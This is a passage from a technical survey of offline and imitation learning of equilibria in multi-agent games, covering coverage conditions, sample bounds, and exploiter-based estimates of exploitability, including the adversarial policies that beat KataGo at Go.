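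A short calculation for one-step games explains where unilateral coverage comes in. Let $\beta(\pi_1,b)$ be the average bonus when player 1 follows $\pi_1$ and player 2 plays $b$. The lower table is never more than two bonuses below the truth, and player 1's policy is the best one for that table, so it does at least as well there as the equilibrium policy $\pi_1^\star$:

$$\underline v \;\ge\; \min_b \underline Q(\pi_1^\star,b) \;\ge\; V^\star - 2\max_b \beta(\pi_1^\star,b).$$

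The shortfall involves only joint actions that occur when player 1 plays its equilibrium policy and player 2 plays anything. The same argument applies to player 2 with the roles swapped. Bonuses on all other joint actions can be arbitrarily large.

In the example above, with an unlimited log, the lower table equals the first version of the game and the upper table equals the second. Player 1 chooses up and player 2 chooses right. The bound on the gap is $0.75-0.25 = 0.5$, and the true gap is 0.5 in both versions. Tossing coins would have given a gap of 0.25, so pessimism does not minimise the worst-case gap when coverage fails, but its bound is still correct.

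With a sharper bonus, the method needs $\widetilde O(C^\star H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. Apart from the factor $C^\star$, this matches the leading term for Nash-VI, which collects its own data. In the earlier example with $H=10$, $S=100$ and ten actions per player, the bound is $10^7C^\star/\varepsilon^2$. If the equilibrium always reaches some state and each player's equilibrium action there is deterministic, then $C^\star$ is at least 19, because the log's visits to that state must be split among the 19 joint actions in which at most one player deviates.

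### One bonus for the whole policy

The factor $AB$ comes from adding a separate bonus for every joint action. Cui and Du's follow-up, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, reduced it to $A+B$. Suppose we want a cautious estimate of the average of 100 unknown quantities and have 100 noisy observations of each. Each quantity's own average has an error of about 0.1, so subtracting a margin of that size from each one lowers the final estimate by 0.1. But the errors largely cancel in the overall average of 10,000 observations, which is accurate to about 0.01, so a margin of 0.01 would have been enough.

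A randomised policy is an average over joint actions in the same way. If the players use $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a state, the old and new bonuses are roughly

$$H\sum_{a,b}\pi_1(a)\pi_2(b)\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n(a,b)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}\frac{\pi_1(a)^2\pi_2(b)^2}{n(a,b)}\;\ell\,\iota}\,.$$

The factor $\ell$ is necessary because the learner chooses its policies after seeing the data, so the error bound has to hold for all policies at once. The number of points in a grid fine enough to approximate every pair of randomised policies is exponential in $A+B$, and $\ell$ is the logarithm of that number, so it is about $A+B$.

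If both players randomise uniformly and the log contains each joint action $N$ times, the old bonus is $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$ and the new one is $H\sqrt{(A+B)\iota/(ABN)}$. Reaching the same bonus then takes one fifth of the data when each player has ten actions, and 1/500 of the data when each has 1,000. A deterministic policy gets no benefit because there is nothing to average, so single-agent learning does not need the improvement, since a single-agent problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

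The new bonus is convex in each player's policy but not linear, so a linear program no longer solves each state. Because of the convexity, the opponent's worst reply is still a single action, and player 1 has to maximise a concave function, which standard methods do efficiently.

### Many players: minimising an upper bound on the gap

With arbitrary rewards and more players, no single table has a lower and an upper version that settle the matter. Instead, Cui and Du construct an upper bound on NashConv that the learner can evaluate for any product policy:

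$$F(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\overline V_i^{\,\dagger,\pi_{-i}} - \underline V_i^{\,\pi}\Big].$$

The first term is an optimistic estimate of agent $i$'s best-response value, and the second is a pessimistic estimate of what it earns under $\pi$. The learner returns the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises $F$. For an equilibrium $\pi^\star$,

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; F(\hat\pi) \;\le\; F(\pi^\star).$$

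At an equilibrium, the true best-response values equal the true values, so $F(\pi^\star)$ consists only of estimation errors. The errors are in the estimated values of $\pi^\star$ and of policies in which one agent deviates from it, and unilateral coverage means that the data cover these policies. The amount of data needed grows with $\sum_iA_i$ instead of $\prod_iA_i$.

Cui and Du explain that this does not contradict the exponential lower bounds on finding Nash equilibria in games with many players, because a log with unilateral coverage already contains information about where the equilibrium is. Minimising $F$ is still PPAD-hard in general, because doing so with unlimited data would solve the game exactly.

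The bound also depends on the log's coverage, so every joint action that the equilibrium uses must appear in the log at least once. If ten agents each randomise over ten actions, this alone takes $10^{10}$ episodes. The sum of the action counts is therefore informative mainly for equilibria that use few joint actions.

If the trainer has a list of candidate policies, the bound depends on the logarithm of the list's length instead. With 1,000 candidates, 100 states and ten steps, the factor is about 14, compared with 100 for ten agents with ten actions each. The learned policy is close to the best one on the list, which may not be an equilibrium.

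Later papers use unilateral coverage in other settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies logs that contain people's preferences instead of rewards, some of them corrupted. With $m$ data points, $n$ agents and a corrupted fraction $\epsilon$, its method reaches a gap of order $n\epsilon + n/\sqrt m$ if the log covers everything. More data shrinks only the second term. With ten agents and 1% corruption, the first term stays at about 0.1, ignoring constants. The paper then weakens the requirement from full to unilateral coverage. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) considers zero-sum games in which the players have different information, which affects the equilibrium and therefore which deviations the log must contain.

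### Replacing pessimism with a reference policy

The bonuses are hard to tune and hard to construct for games with very many states. Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), a method from *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, replaces them with a penalty on each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, such as a policy trained earlier or a model of human play. The penalty at each step is $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

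Working backwards, ROSE fits a function $\hat Q$ to the logged rewards plus the estimated value of the next state, using ordinary least squares. In each state it then computes the equilibrium of the penalised one-step game, which is unique. It uses the estimates as they are, with nothing added or subtracted. The penalty does the work of pessimism, because a player's best response has the form

$$\hat\pi_1(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_1^{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_2}[\hat Q(s,a,b)]\big).$$

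If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, the exponential can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of $e$. An action with a reference probability of 0.001 therefore never gets a probability above about 0.0027, even if its reward is greatly overestimated.

Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap of the penalised game shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ logged episodes, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the pessimistic methods. A second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces the exact equilibrium computation with $T$ rounds of small multiplicative updates, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. The guarantee covers the final policy, so the algorithm doesn't need to store and average the earlier ones.

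Chen and Zhang, whose error split appeared in the third section, extend the approach to any number of players with arbitrary rewards, but only in one-step games. They also change the coverage condition. Ordinary unilateral coverage refers to an equilibrium that nobody knows until learning has succeeded. Their condition refers to the known reference policy instead, so anyone can check it before learning starts. It requires the log to cover every joint policy in which one player deviates from the reference and the others follow it.

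In a one-step game, the operator can also satisfy the condition easily by picking one agent at random in each round to play a uniformly random action while the others follow the reference. With ten agents and ten actions each, any joint action is then at most 100 times as likely under one agent's deviation as in the log. In longer games, random actions may take exponentially long to reach a remote state, so the operator needs to explore more deliberately.

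Two drawbacks offset these advantages. First, Chen and Zhang's bound for $m$ players contains a factor of $e^{\eta m}$, because each player's policy can differ from the reference by a factor of up to $e^\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ and ten players, $e^{\eta m}$ is about 22,000. Second, the bound applies to the penalised game. If the reference is uniform over $A$ actions, a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that a player can gain at most $\varepsilon + \log(A)/\eta$ by deviating in the original one-step game. With ten actions, reducing the second term to 0.1 requires $\eta = 23$, which makes $e^{\eta m}$ about $10^{20}$ for two players.

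A good reference policy reduces the problem. If the reference already plays each player's best response half the time, the second term is $0.69/\eta$, so $\eta = 7$ is enough and the factor for two players is about $10^6$. The method is therefore best for improving a policy that is already reasonable. For CCEs, Chen and Zhang give a simpler iterative algorithm with the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

### Demonstrations without rewards: the value gap and the Nash gap

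In imitation learning, the data contain states and actions but no rewards. The learner copies an expert, which the theory usually assumes to be playing an equilibrium $\pi^E$. One way to judge the copy $\pi$ is the value gap, the most that any agent loses when everyone follows the copy instead of the expert:

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i\big(V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi}\big).$$

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this may not be enough with a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier version's recommendations. If all drivers obey the app, a value gap of zero means that every driver does at least as well as before. If drivers may choose other routes, the important question is whether any of them gains by doing so. The Nash gap measures this when the app's recommendations to different drivers are independent.

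Let agent $i$ deviate in some way $\phi$, and write $V_i^{\phi,\pi}$ for its value if the others follow $\pi$. Its gain is

$$V_i^{\phi,\pi} - V_i^{\pi} = \big(V_i^{\phi,\pi} - V_i^{\phi,\pi^E}\big) + \big(V_i^{\phi,\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi^E}\big) + \big(V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi}\big).$$

The last bracket is at most the value gap, and the middle one is never positive if the expert plays an equilibrium. The first bracket compares how the learner's and the expert's policies respond to the deviation. It may depend on states that the expert never visits, so the demonstrations do not constrain it. With only one agent, the first bracket is zero because no one else can respond, and the value gap and the gain from deviating are equal.

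### A perfect copy with a large Nash gap

Tang and colleagues prove that the first bracket can be as large as the horizon allows, even with unlimited demonstrations. In their game, two agents with three actions each share one reward, which depends only on the state.

- In the start state, the joint action (2, 1) leads to a side state. Every other joint action leads to a chain of states with no reward.
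- In the side state, (2, 1) leads to a chain that pays 1 at every remaining step. Every other joint action leads to the chain with no reward.

The expert plays (1, 1) in the start state and would play (3, 3) in the side state. This is an equilibrium. If agent 1 alone switches to action 2, the agents reach the side state, but agent 2 plays 3 there, so they get no reward whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 cannot reach the side state on its own.

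The learner copies the expert in the start state and along the chain, but plays (1, 1) in the side state. It visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does, so its value gap is zero under any reward function. But agent 1 can deviate by playing 2 in the start state and again in the side state, where agent 2 plays 1. The agents then reach the rewarding chain at step 3 and collect a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $H-2$ steps. The expert's Nash gap is 0 and the learner's is $H-2$, which is 8 when $H=10$.

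Using the demonstrations differently would not help, because the side state never occurs in them. Even if the learner randomised uniformly in that state, agent 2 would play action 1 with probability $1/3$, which leaves a gap of $(H-2)/3$.

The agents share a reward, so the deviation here benefits both of them, and the expert's equilibrium was a poor one. The large gap means that agents have a reason to abandon the copied policy, but not that anyone is harmed. In the zero-sum example below, one player's deviation does harm the other.

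*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the expert visits every state, a learner that matches how often the expert takes each action in each state recovers the expert's policy everywhere, so its Nash gap is zero, like the expert's. Matching only how often the expert visits each state is not enough, even if the expert visits all of them. In the paper's three-state example, the expert earns 2/3 per step on average, while another joint policy visits the states equally often and earns −1 per step. One agent could undo this loss by itself, so the gap is at least 5/3 per step, or about 167 in total with $\gamma = 0.99$.

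### From copying errors to gaps

In practice, learners copy the expert imperfectly. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Tang and colleagues show that if its average error over the expert's states is $\epsilon$, the value gap is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and ten steps, $\epsilon H^2$ is 0.1.

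Tang and colleagues' bound on the gain from deviating uses two more quantities. Let $\beta$ be the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state, and $u$ the largest loss from a single wrong action if the expert's policy takes over afterwards. The bound is then of order $\epsilon uH/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and the same error and horizon, it is 10, which is too large to be informative in a game with rewards between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the factor $1/\beta$ is unavoidable for behaviour cloning. This factor also remains if the learner practises in the environment without further help from the expert, although such practice improves the bound on the value gap.

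Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove the factor. MALICE weights each demonstrated state by how often a deviating agent would visit it, then minimises the largest weighted error over all agents and deviations. Rare states still appear only a few times in the demonstrations, so a small weighted error is harder to achieve. BLADES lets agents deviate in the environment and asks the expert what it would do in the states they reach. Both algorithms bring the bound to order $\epsilon uH$, or 0.01 here. But they loop over every possible deviation, and an agent with ten actions in each of 100 states has $10^{1000}$ ways to change its recommended actions. The paper leaves practical versions to future work.

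**Special experts.** Copying is much safer if each agent's expert policy is a best response to anything the others do, which is called a dominant strategy. In this case, Bergerault and colleagues prove that with $n$ agents and a cloning error of $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error must be at most 0.000025 to guarantee a gap of at most 1. The bound does not require coverage because the best response is known to be the expert's own policy.

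For other equilibria, the numerator has an additional term $\delta(\epsilon)$, the furthest an agent's best response can move when the other agents' policies move by $\epsilon$. Both distances are averages over the states that the expert visits. Bergerault and colleagues show that, in the worst case, $\delta$ takes its largest possible value even for tiny errors. In their example, the expert passes through a long chain of states before it reaches the one that matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a chain of 986 states is long enough. The expert spends so little time in the last state that a completely wrong policy there barely changes the average error, but it changes the other player's best response in every state. Their experiments indicate that an entropy penalty on the policies, which makes best responses change more gradually, reduces this sensitivity.

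The copying error is also a poor guide to how small the Nash gap could be. Bergerault and colleagues study the smallest Nash gap possible among policies with a given error in matching the expert's state and action frequencies. Computing this minimum is PPAD-hard, even in one-step games with two players and known rewards.

### What the demonstrations must cover, and what queries can replace

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, measured how much data imitation takes in two-player zero-sum games. Earlier that year, five of the six authors had defined a deviation concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a player visits a state when best-responding to an opponent who follows the expert's policy and how often the demonstrations contain that state. If the coefficient is infinite for best responses to the expert's policies,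 every learner that uses only demonstrations can have a gap on the order of $H$.

The 2025 paper uses a three-state game to show that a finite coefficient is still not enough. Player 2 starts by choosing between a safe state, where both players earn nothing, and a contest, where player 1 has the advantage if it plays correctly. At equilibrium, player 2 never enters the contest. Entering is not a best response to the expert, so the coefficient is finite. But the learner does not know how to play the contest, so player 2 may profit by entering against the learner.

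Suppose that in the contest one of player 1's two actions earns 0.2 per step and the other loses 1, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which is which. If it randomises evenly, it loses 0.4 per step on average, and any other choice is worse in one of the two cases. If the contest lasts for the remaining $H-1$ steps, player 2 gains $0.4(H-1)$ by entering, or 3.6 when $H=10$. Freihaut and colleagues prove that, in their own construction, every learner without access to the expert has a gap of at least $(H-1)/60$.

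The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on a larger coefficient, $C_{\max}$, which accounts for best responses to every possible policy, including bad ones that a learner might end up with. In the worst case, every method that uses only demonstrations needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Behaviour cloning needs at most $\widetilde O(H^4SA_{\max}C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2)$, where $A_{\max}$ is the larger action count, so its dependence on $\varepsilon$ is optimal among these methods.

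The coefficient disappears if the learner can ask the expert what it would do in any state the learner reaches. MURMAIL, the first algorithm to achieve this, needs up to $\widetilde O(H^{12}S^4A_{\max}^5/\varepsilon^8)$ queries, so halving the gap $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. Freihaut and colleagues reduced the bound to $\widetilde O(H^7S^3A_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^2)$ with MAIL-WARM, so halving the gap multiplies it by four. They also prove that no method can have a better dependence on $\varepsilon$.

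MAIL-WARM first learns how to reach the states that a deviating player could lead the game into. For each state and step, it fixes one player's policy to the expert's and rewards the other player only for being in that state at that step. A standard single-agent learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the state, if it is reachable. Finally, MAIL-WARM plays these policies, queries the expert along the way, and learns from the answers. It never needs the game's real rewards.

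With $H=10$, $S=100$, ten actions per player and $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are $10^{25}$ queries for MURMAIL and $10^{16}$ for MAIL-WARM. Behaviour cloning needs $10^7C_{\max}^2$ demonstrations, so its bound is lower than MAIL-WARM's if $C_{\max}$ is below about 30,000. In experiments that included grid worlds, MAIL-WARM did better than other interactive algorithms in games where behaviour cloning failed. Queries are realistic if the expert is a program that can act in any state, but not if the data are logs of past drivers, who cannot say what they would have done in situations they never faced.

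### Similar states and more than two players

The impossibility results assume that a learner can infer nothing about a state it has not seen, but in practice unseen states often resemble seen ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study linear games, in which each agent has its own $d$ features, as in the online methods for games with very many states. Each agent's rewards and transition probabilities need to be linear in its features only when averaged over the other agents' expert actions, whereas the online methods require this for many possible policies of the other agents.

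Viano and colleagues replace $C_{\max}$ with a coefficient that measures whether the demonstrations cover the features a deviation would produce. Suppose half of the demonstrations have the features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and a deviation leads to an unseen state with the features (0.6, 0.8). $C_{\max}$ is infinite, but the new coefficient is $\sqrt2$, because the unseen state's features are a linear combination of those in the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $d$ and to the square of the new coefficient. If the features give every state its own entry, the new coefficient is also infinite when a deviation leads to an unseen state. If they are too coarse, the linearity assumption fails.

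They also give an interactive algorithm whose data requirement depends on the number of features, not on the number of states or any coverage coefficient. A neural-network version clearly outperformed behaviour cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

Impossibility results for two players also hold for larger groups, because we can add agents whose actions change nothing, but this argument does not extend guarantees. Viano and colleagues prove their guarantee for any number of agents with arbitrary rewards. Since a table of states and actions is a special case of linear features, behaviour cloning also has a guarantee in tabular games with many agents, provided that the expert's policy is a limit of smooth policies in the chosen features.

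| Guarantee | What the learner has | Agents | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, pessimistic Nash value iteration | Log with rewards | Two | Zero-sum |
| Cui and Du, one bonus per policy | Log with rewards | Two | Zero-sum |
| Cui and Du, minimising $F$ | Log with rewards | Any number | No efficient computation |
| *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* | Log with rewards, reference policy | Two | Zero-sum, penalised gap |
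| Chen and Zhang | Log with rewards, reference policy | Any number | One step, penalised gap |
| Tang and colleagues | Demonstrations of every state, or queries | Any number | Correlated equilibrium; loops over all deviations |
| Bergerault and colleagues | Demonstrations | Any number | Dominant strategies or stable best responses |
| Freihaut and colleagues | Demonstrations or queries | Two | Zero-sum |
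| Viano and colleagues | Demonstrations or queries | Any number | Linear in known features |

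## Estimating the gap when the game is too large to solve

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute the Nash gap of a Go program by backward induction. Researchers instead train an opponent to exploit the program and measure how much it wins. This works for any agents that can play many games, however they were made. It gives only a lower bound on the gap, and that bound can be far too low if the opponent is badly trained.

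### Training an exploiter

When all agents but one have frozen policies, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning can search for a best response. The policy that comes out of this search is an exploiter. For a joint policy $\pi$ with $m$ agents, the procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze every policy, play a batch of episodes from the chosen starting states, and average each agent's total reward. One batch gives the estimates $\hat V_i^{\pi}$ for all $m$ agents.
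2. Choose an agent $i$ and train an exploiter in its place while the other agents keep playing their frozen policies.
3. Stop the training, play a new batch of episodes with the exploiter as agent $i$, and average its total reward to get $\hat V_i^{\text{expl}}$.
4. Subtract to get the estimated gain, $\hat g_i = \hat V_i^{\text{expl}} - \hat V_i^{\pi}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other agents, then take the largest gain or the sum.

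The frozen agents should play exactly as they will in use, with the same randomness and the same amount of search. The exploiter may query their policies while it trains, but during play it should see only what agent $i$ would see. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes an exploiter for poker that searches ahead using the opponent's policy and samples the opponent's hidden cards from the distribution that policy implies. Searching with the real cards would overstate the gain, because no player can see the opponent's hidden cards.

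*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the procedure to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each seat. In the three-player game, two frozen copies of Solly filled the other seats. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Subtracting what Solly itself earns in each seat would turn these rewards into deviation gains.

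### Why a small estimate proves little

The best-response value is the maximum over all of an agent's policies. The exploiter is one of those policies, so its value can't exceed that maximum, and apart from sampling error the measured gain is at most the true gain. In the stop-or-go example, player 1's true gain is 0.19. An exploiter that learned to go every time but kept the old mix of heads and tails would earn 0.62 instead of 0.61, a measured gain of 0.01.

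An estimate of $0.05 \pm 0.02$ therefore supports the claim that the gap is at least 0.03, but not that it is at most 0.07. An upper bound needs a different method, such as exact computation or Nash-VI's certificate, and both need tables that cover every state.

Timbers and colleagues checked how much of the gap their exploiters missed in games where the exact gap is known. The table gives NashConv, with the last two rows in big blinds, the standard betting unit in poker.

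| Game | Frozen policy | Found by exploiters | Exact | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Trained network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Trained network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Leduc poker | Uniformly random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| No-limit hold'em, few bet sizes | Uniformly random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
| No-limit hold'em, few bet sizes | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

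An exploiter can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own chess program, and their exploiter learned to beat the version from 50,000 training updates but not versions from 100,000 updates or more. The researchers think it had nothing to learn from because it could not find a first win. The chess program was still far from perfect. With search, it beat level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish but none of the higher levels. The exploiter's failure therefore did not show that the gap was small.

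A common remedy is a curriculum, in which the exploiter first plays weak versions of its target and moves on to stronger ones as it starts to win.

### How many episodes the estimate needs

Even a perfect best response leaves sampling error, because the estimates are averages over a finite number of episodes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error without any assumption about how the returns vary. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ independent episodes is within $t$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

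$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400 episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 10 instead, the same absolute error takes 100 times as many.

An evaluation of $m$ agents needs $2m$ values, and all of them must be accurate at once. The simplest correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of values, which puts $\ln(4m/\delta)$ in the formula. With ten agents, each batch needs about 33,400 episodes. The 11 batches, one for the original joint policy and one for each exploiter, need about 368,000 episodes in total. The correction adds few episodes to each batch because the number of agents appears only inside the logarithm.

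If each value estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, an agent's gain, which is the difference of two values, can be off by 0.02. Reducing this to 0.01 takes four times as many episodes. NashConv sums the gains, so with ten agents it could be off by 0.2, although independent errors will partly cancel.

Choosing the best of several exploiters introduces another error. Suppose that ten exploiters all gain nothing, and a trainer scores each on 2,500 games that end in a win or a loss. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the highest of the ten will show a gain of about 0.015 on average. Picking the best exploiter with one batch of games and scoring it with another removes this error. The same error and fix apply to picking the best checkpoint from a single training run.

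### Games whose value is known

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, both players have the same options and the value is zero. If both seats use the same policy, that policy earns zero against itself, so there is no need to estimate that return. The exploiter's average return is therefore the gain, which equals both the Nash gap and the policy's exploitability. NashConv is twice as large. One batch of 18,400 episodes estimates the gain to within 0.01. In a general two-player game, the same accuracy takes three batches of about 101,500 episodes each.

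Assigning seats at random makes many games symmetric. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, the value is then 1/2, and an exploiter's average score of $p$ means the possible gain from deviating is at least $p - 1/2$. A score below 1/2 gives no useful bound, because copying the frozen policy would score 1/2 on average.

This baseline also shows when an exploiter needs more training. *GARIP* (2026) proposes a self-play method for two-player games and measures robustness by the win rate of a freshly trained exploiter. Against ordinary self-play, which the paper includes for comparison, that win rate stayed at 0.79 in Connect Four. In Animal Shogi, a small variant of Japanese chess, it fell from 0.52 to 0.35 to 0.28 as the target's training went from 250 to 500 to 1,000 updates. If the players start equally often and draws are rare, a copy of the target would win about half the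 games, so the exploiter had not caught up with its target at 500 or 1,000 updates. The falling win rates show that the target became harder to beat, but they do not measure the gap.

In a zero-sum game without symmetry, two exploiters are enough to estimate NashConv, because the value of the joint policy cancels when we add the gains.

### Exploiting a superhuman Go program

The best-known use of the method is against KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an exploiter that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. When the exploiter searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against early, weak versions of KataGo first and the strongest version last.

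The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The gap measured with that exploiter had vanished. But a new exploiter, trained against the patched program, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo stronger than the best humans. If the two play each colour equally often, the 95.7% win rate is a gain of at least 0.46 out of a possible 0.5, before allowing for sampling error. The new exploiter lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures it. Training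 the exploiter took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when searching ten million positions per move. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 91% for its true loss rate. Playing more games would be slow, because a move with that much search takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

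KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and a new one, in which an exploiter and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how an existing exploiter and a newly trained or retrained one performed against each defence.

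| Defence | Existing exploiter won | New exploiter won | Positions per move, new exploiter's games | Gain proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passes | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% | 4,096 | 0.46 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% | 4,096 | none |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | none | 65% | 4,096 | 0.15 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 81% | 512 | 0.31 |

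In every row, testing with the existing exploiter would have made the program appear to have almost no weakness. The 47% win rate in the second row does reveal a weakness, because a player that loses to amateurs should never beat KataGo. But it does not prove a deviation gain, since a copy of KataGo would win half the games.

The amount of search matters for the same reason. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the exploiter that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. This drop does not show that enough search removes the gap, because Tseng and colleagues later trained an exploiter that won 56% against a newer network, from May 2024, with the same amount of search. The earlier low score reflected the exploiter's limits at least as much as KataGo's strength.

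Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that version too. To encourage exploration, they trained one exploiter from an early checkpoint instead of a finished exploiter. It found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Exploiters with different starting points can find different weaknesses, so an evaluator should train several and report the largest gain.

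In games like Go, the true gap may be a poor measure of strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. By that measure, the KataGo defences helped a little. Wang and colleagues found that an exploiter needed more computation than before for each point of win rate against a defended network.

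### Benchmarks with exact answers

Some games large enough to be interesting can still be traversed, so their exploitability can be computed exactly. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote fast code to do this for five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players have incomplete information about the board. Each game has millions of situations that a player can tell apart, and the computation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Rudolph and colleagues use the formula that divides the sum of the gains by two.

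Rudolph and colleagues used this code to compare seven deep learning methods over 7,000 training runs, with 350 hyperparameter settings and more than 345,000 hours of processor time. Much earlier work assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), fail in these games and that game-theoretic methods were needed. In this comparison, the game-theoretic methods, including neural fictitious self-play and the population method of Lanctot and colleagues, did not outperform the ordinary ones. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers tuned PPO badly, partly because they scored it by matches against other programs.

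Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on tuned versions of these policy gradient methods. PPO's estimate of an action's value depends partly on the random actions that follow it, which adds noise when a good policy has to randomise. Their method averages over the possible later actions, and its exact exploitability (NashConv divided by the number of players) was more than 15% lower in mid-sized games.

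Very small games are useful for testing the evaluation code itself. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game simulators, lists the exploitability of a uniformly random policy as 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc poker. Timbers and colleagues report 4.74 for Leduc, which is twice as large because it is NashConv. Code that produces neither number for this policy in Leduc has a mistake that should be fixed before moving on to a larger game. Rudolph and colleagues warn against judging learning methods by such games, because a tiny game rewards near-perfect precision in a few recurring situations, while a large one requires sensible play in situations the agent has never seen.

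### Match results are not gaps

For the largest games, many papers report only results from matches against fixed opponents. *BluffJAX* does this for all its games except Kuhn and Leduc, using an opponent trained beforehand. Fan and Farina do it for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu and for two-player no-limit hold'em, because best responses in those games are too hard to evaluate.

Testing a policy against a strong opponent can greatly underestimate its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues had a nearly perfect Leduc player, with an exploitability of about $10^{-5}$, play the trained network from the table above. The player won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. Like uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, a near-equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

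Becker and Sunberg extend the method behind the Go program AlphaZero to games in which both players move at once. At each state, their program solves a small one-step game by repeated updates, which can start from the results of earlier, similar searches. In a small five-step pursuit game, they measured the sum of the players' gains from deviating. After 64 updates per state, this sum averaged 0.251 over 32 paired trials when the search started from scratch and 0.150 when it reused error-free results. The advantage disappeared when the reused results were too inaccurate.

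For the two full-sized problems, a car chase and a satellite that tries to keep another in view, Becker and Sunberg report only matches between versions of their program. In the satellite game, the full version beat plain search by an average of 2.78 points (standard error 0.34) and a version without reuse by 0.73 (standard error 0.30). These results rank the three programs against each other, but a new opponent could still exploit the best of them heavily.

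### Language-model agents

One-step games with two actions are simple enough that we can measure a language model's exploitability directly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (2026) tested six models in an asymmetric version of matching pennies. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Column earns $2u$ for a mismatch (Top and Right, or Bottom and Left) and $u$ for a match. Row earns $u$ for a mismatch, $ku$ for Top and Left, and $2u$ for Bottom and Right. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever $k$ is, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$.

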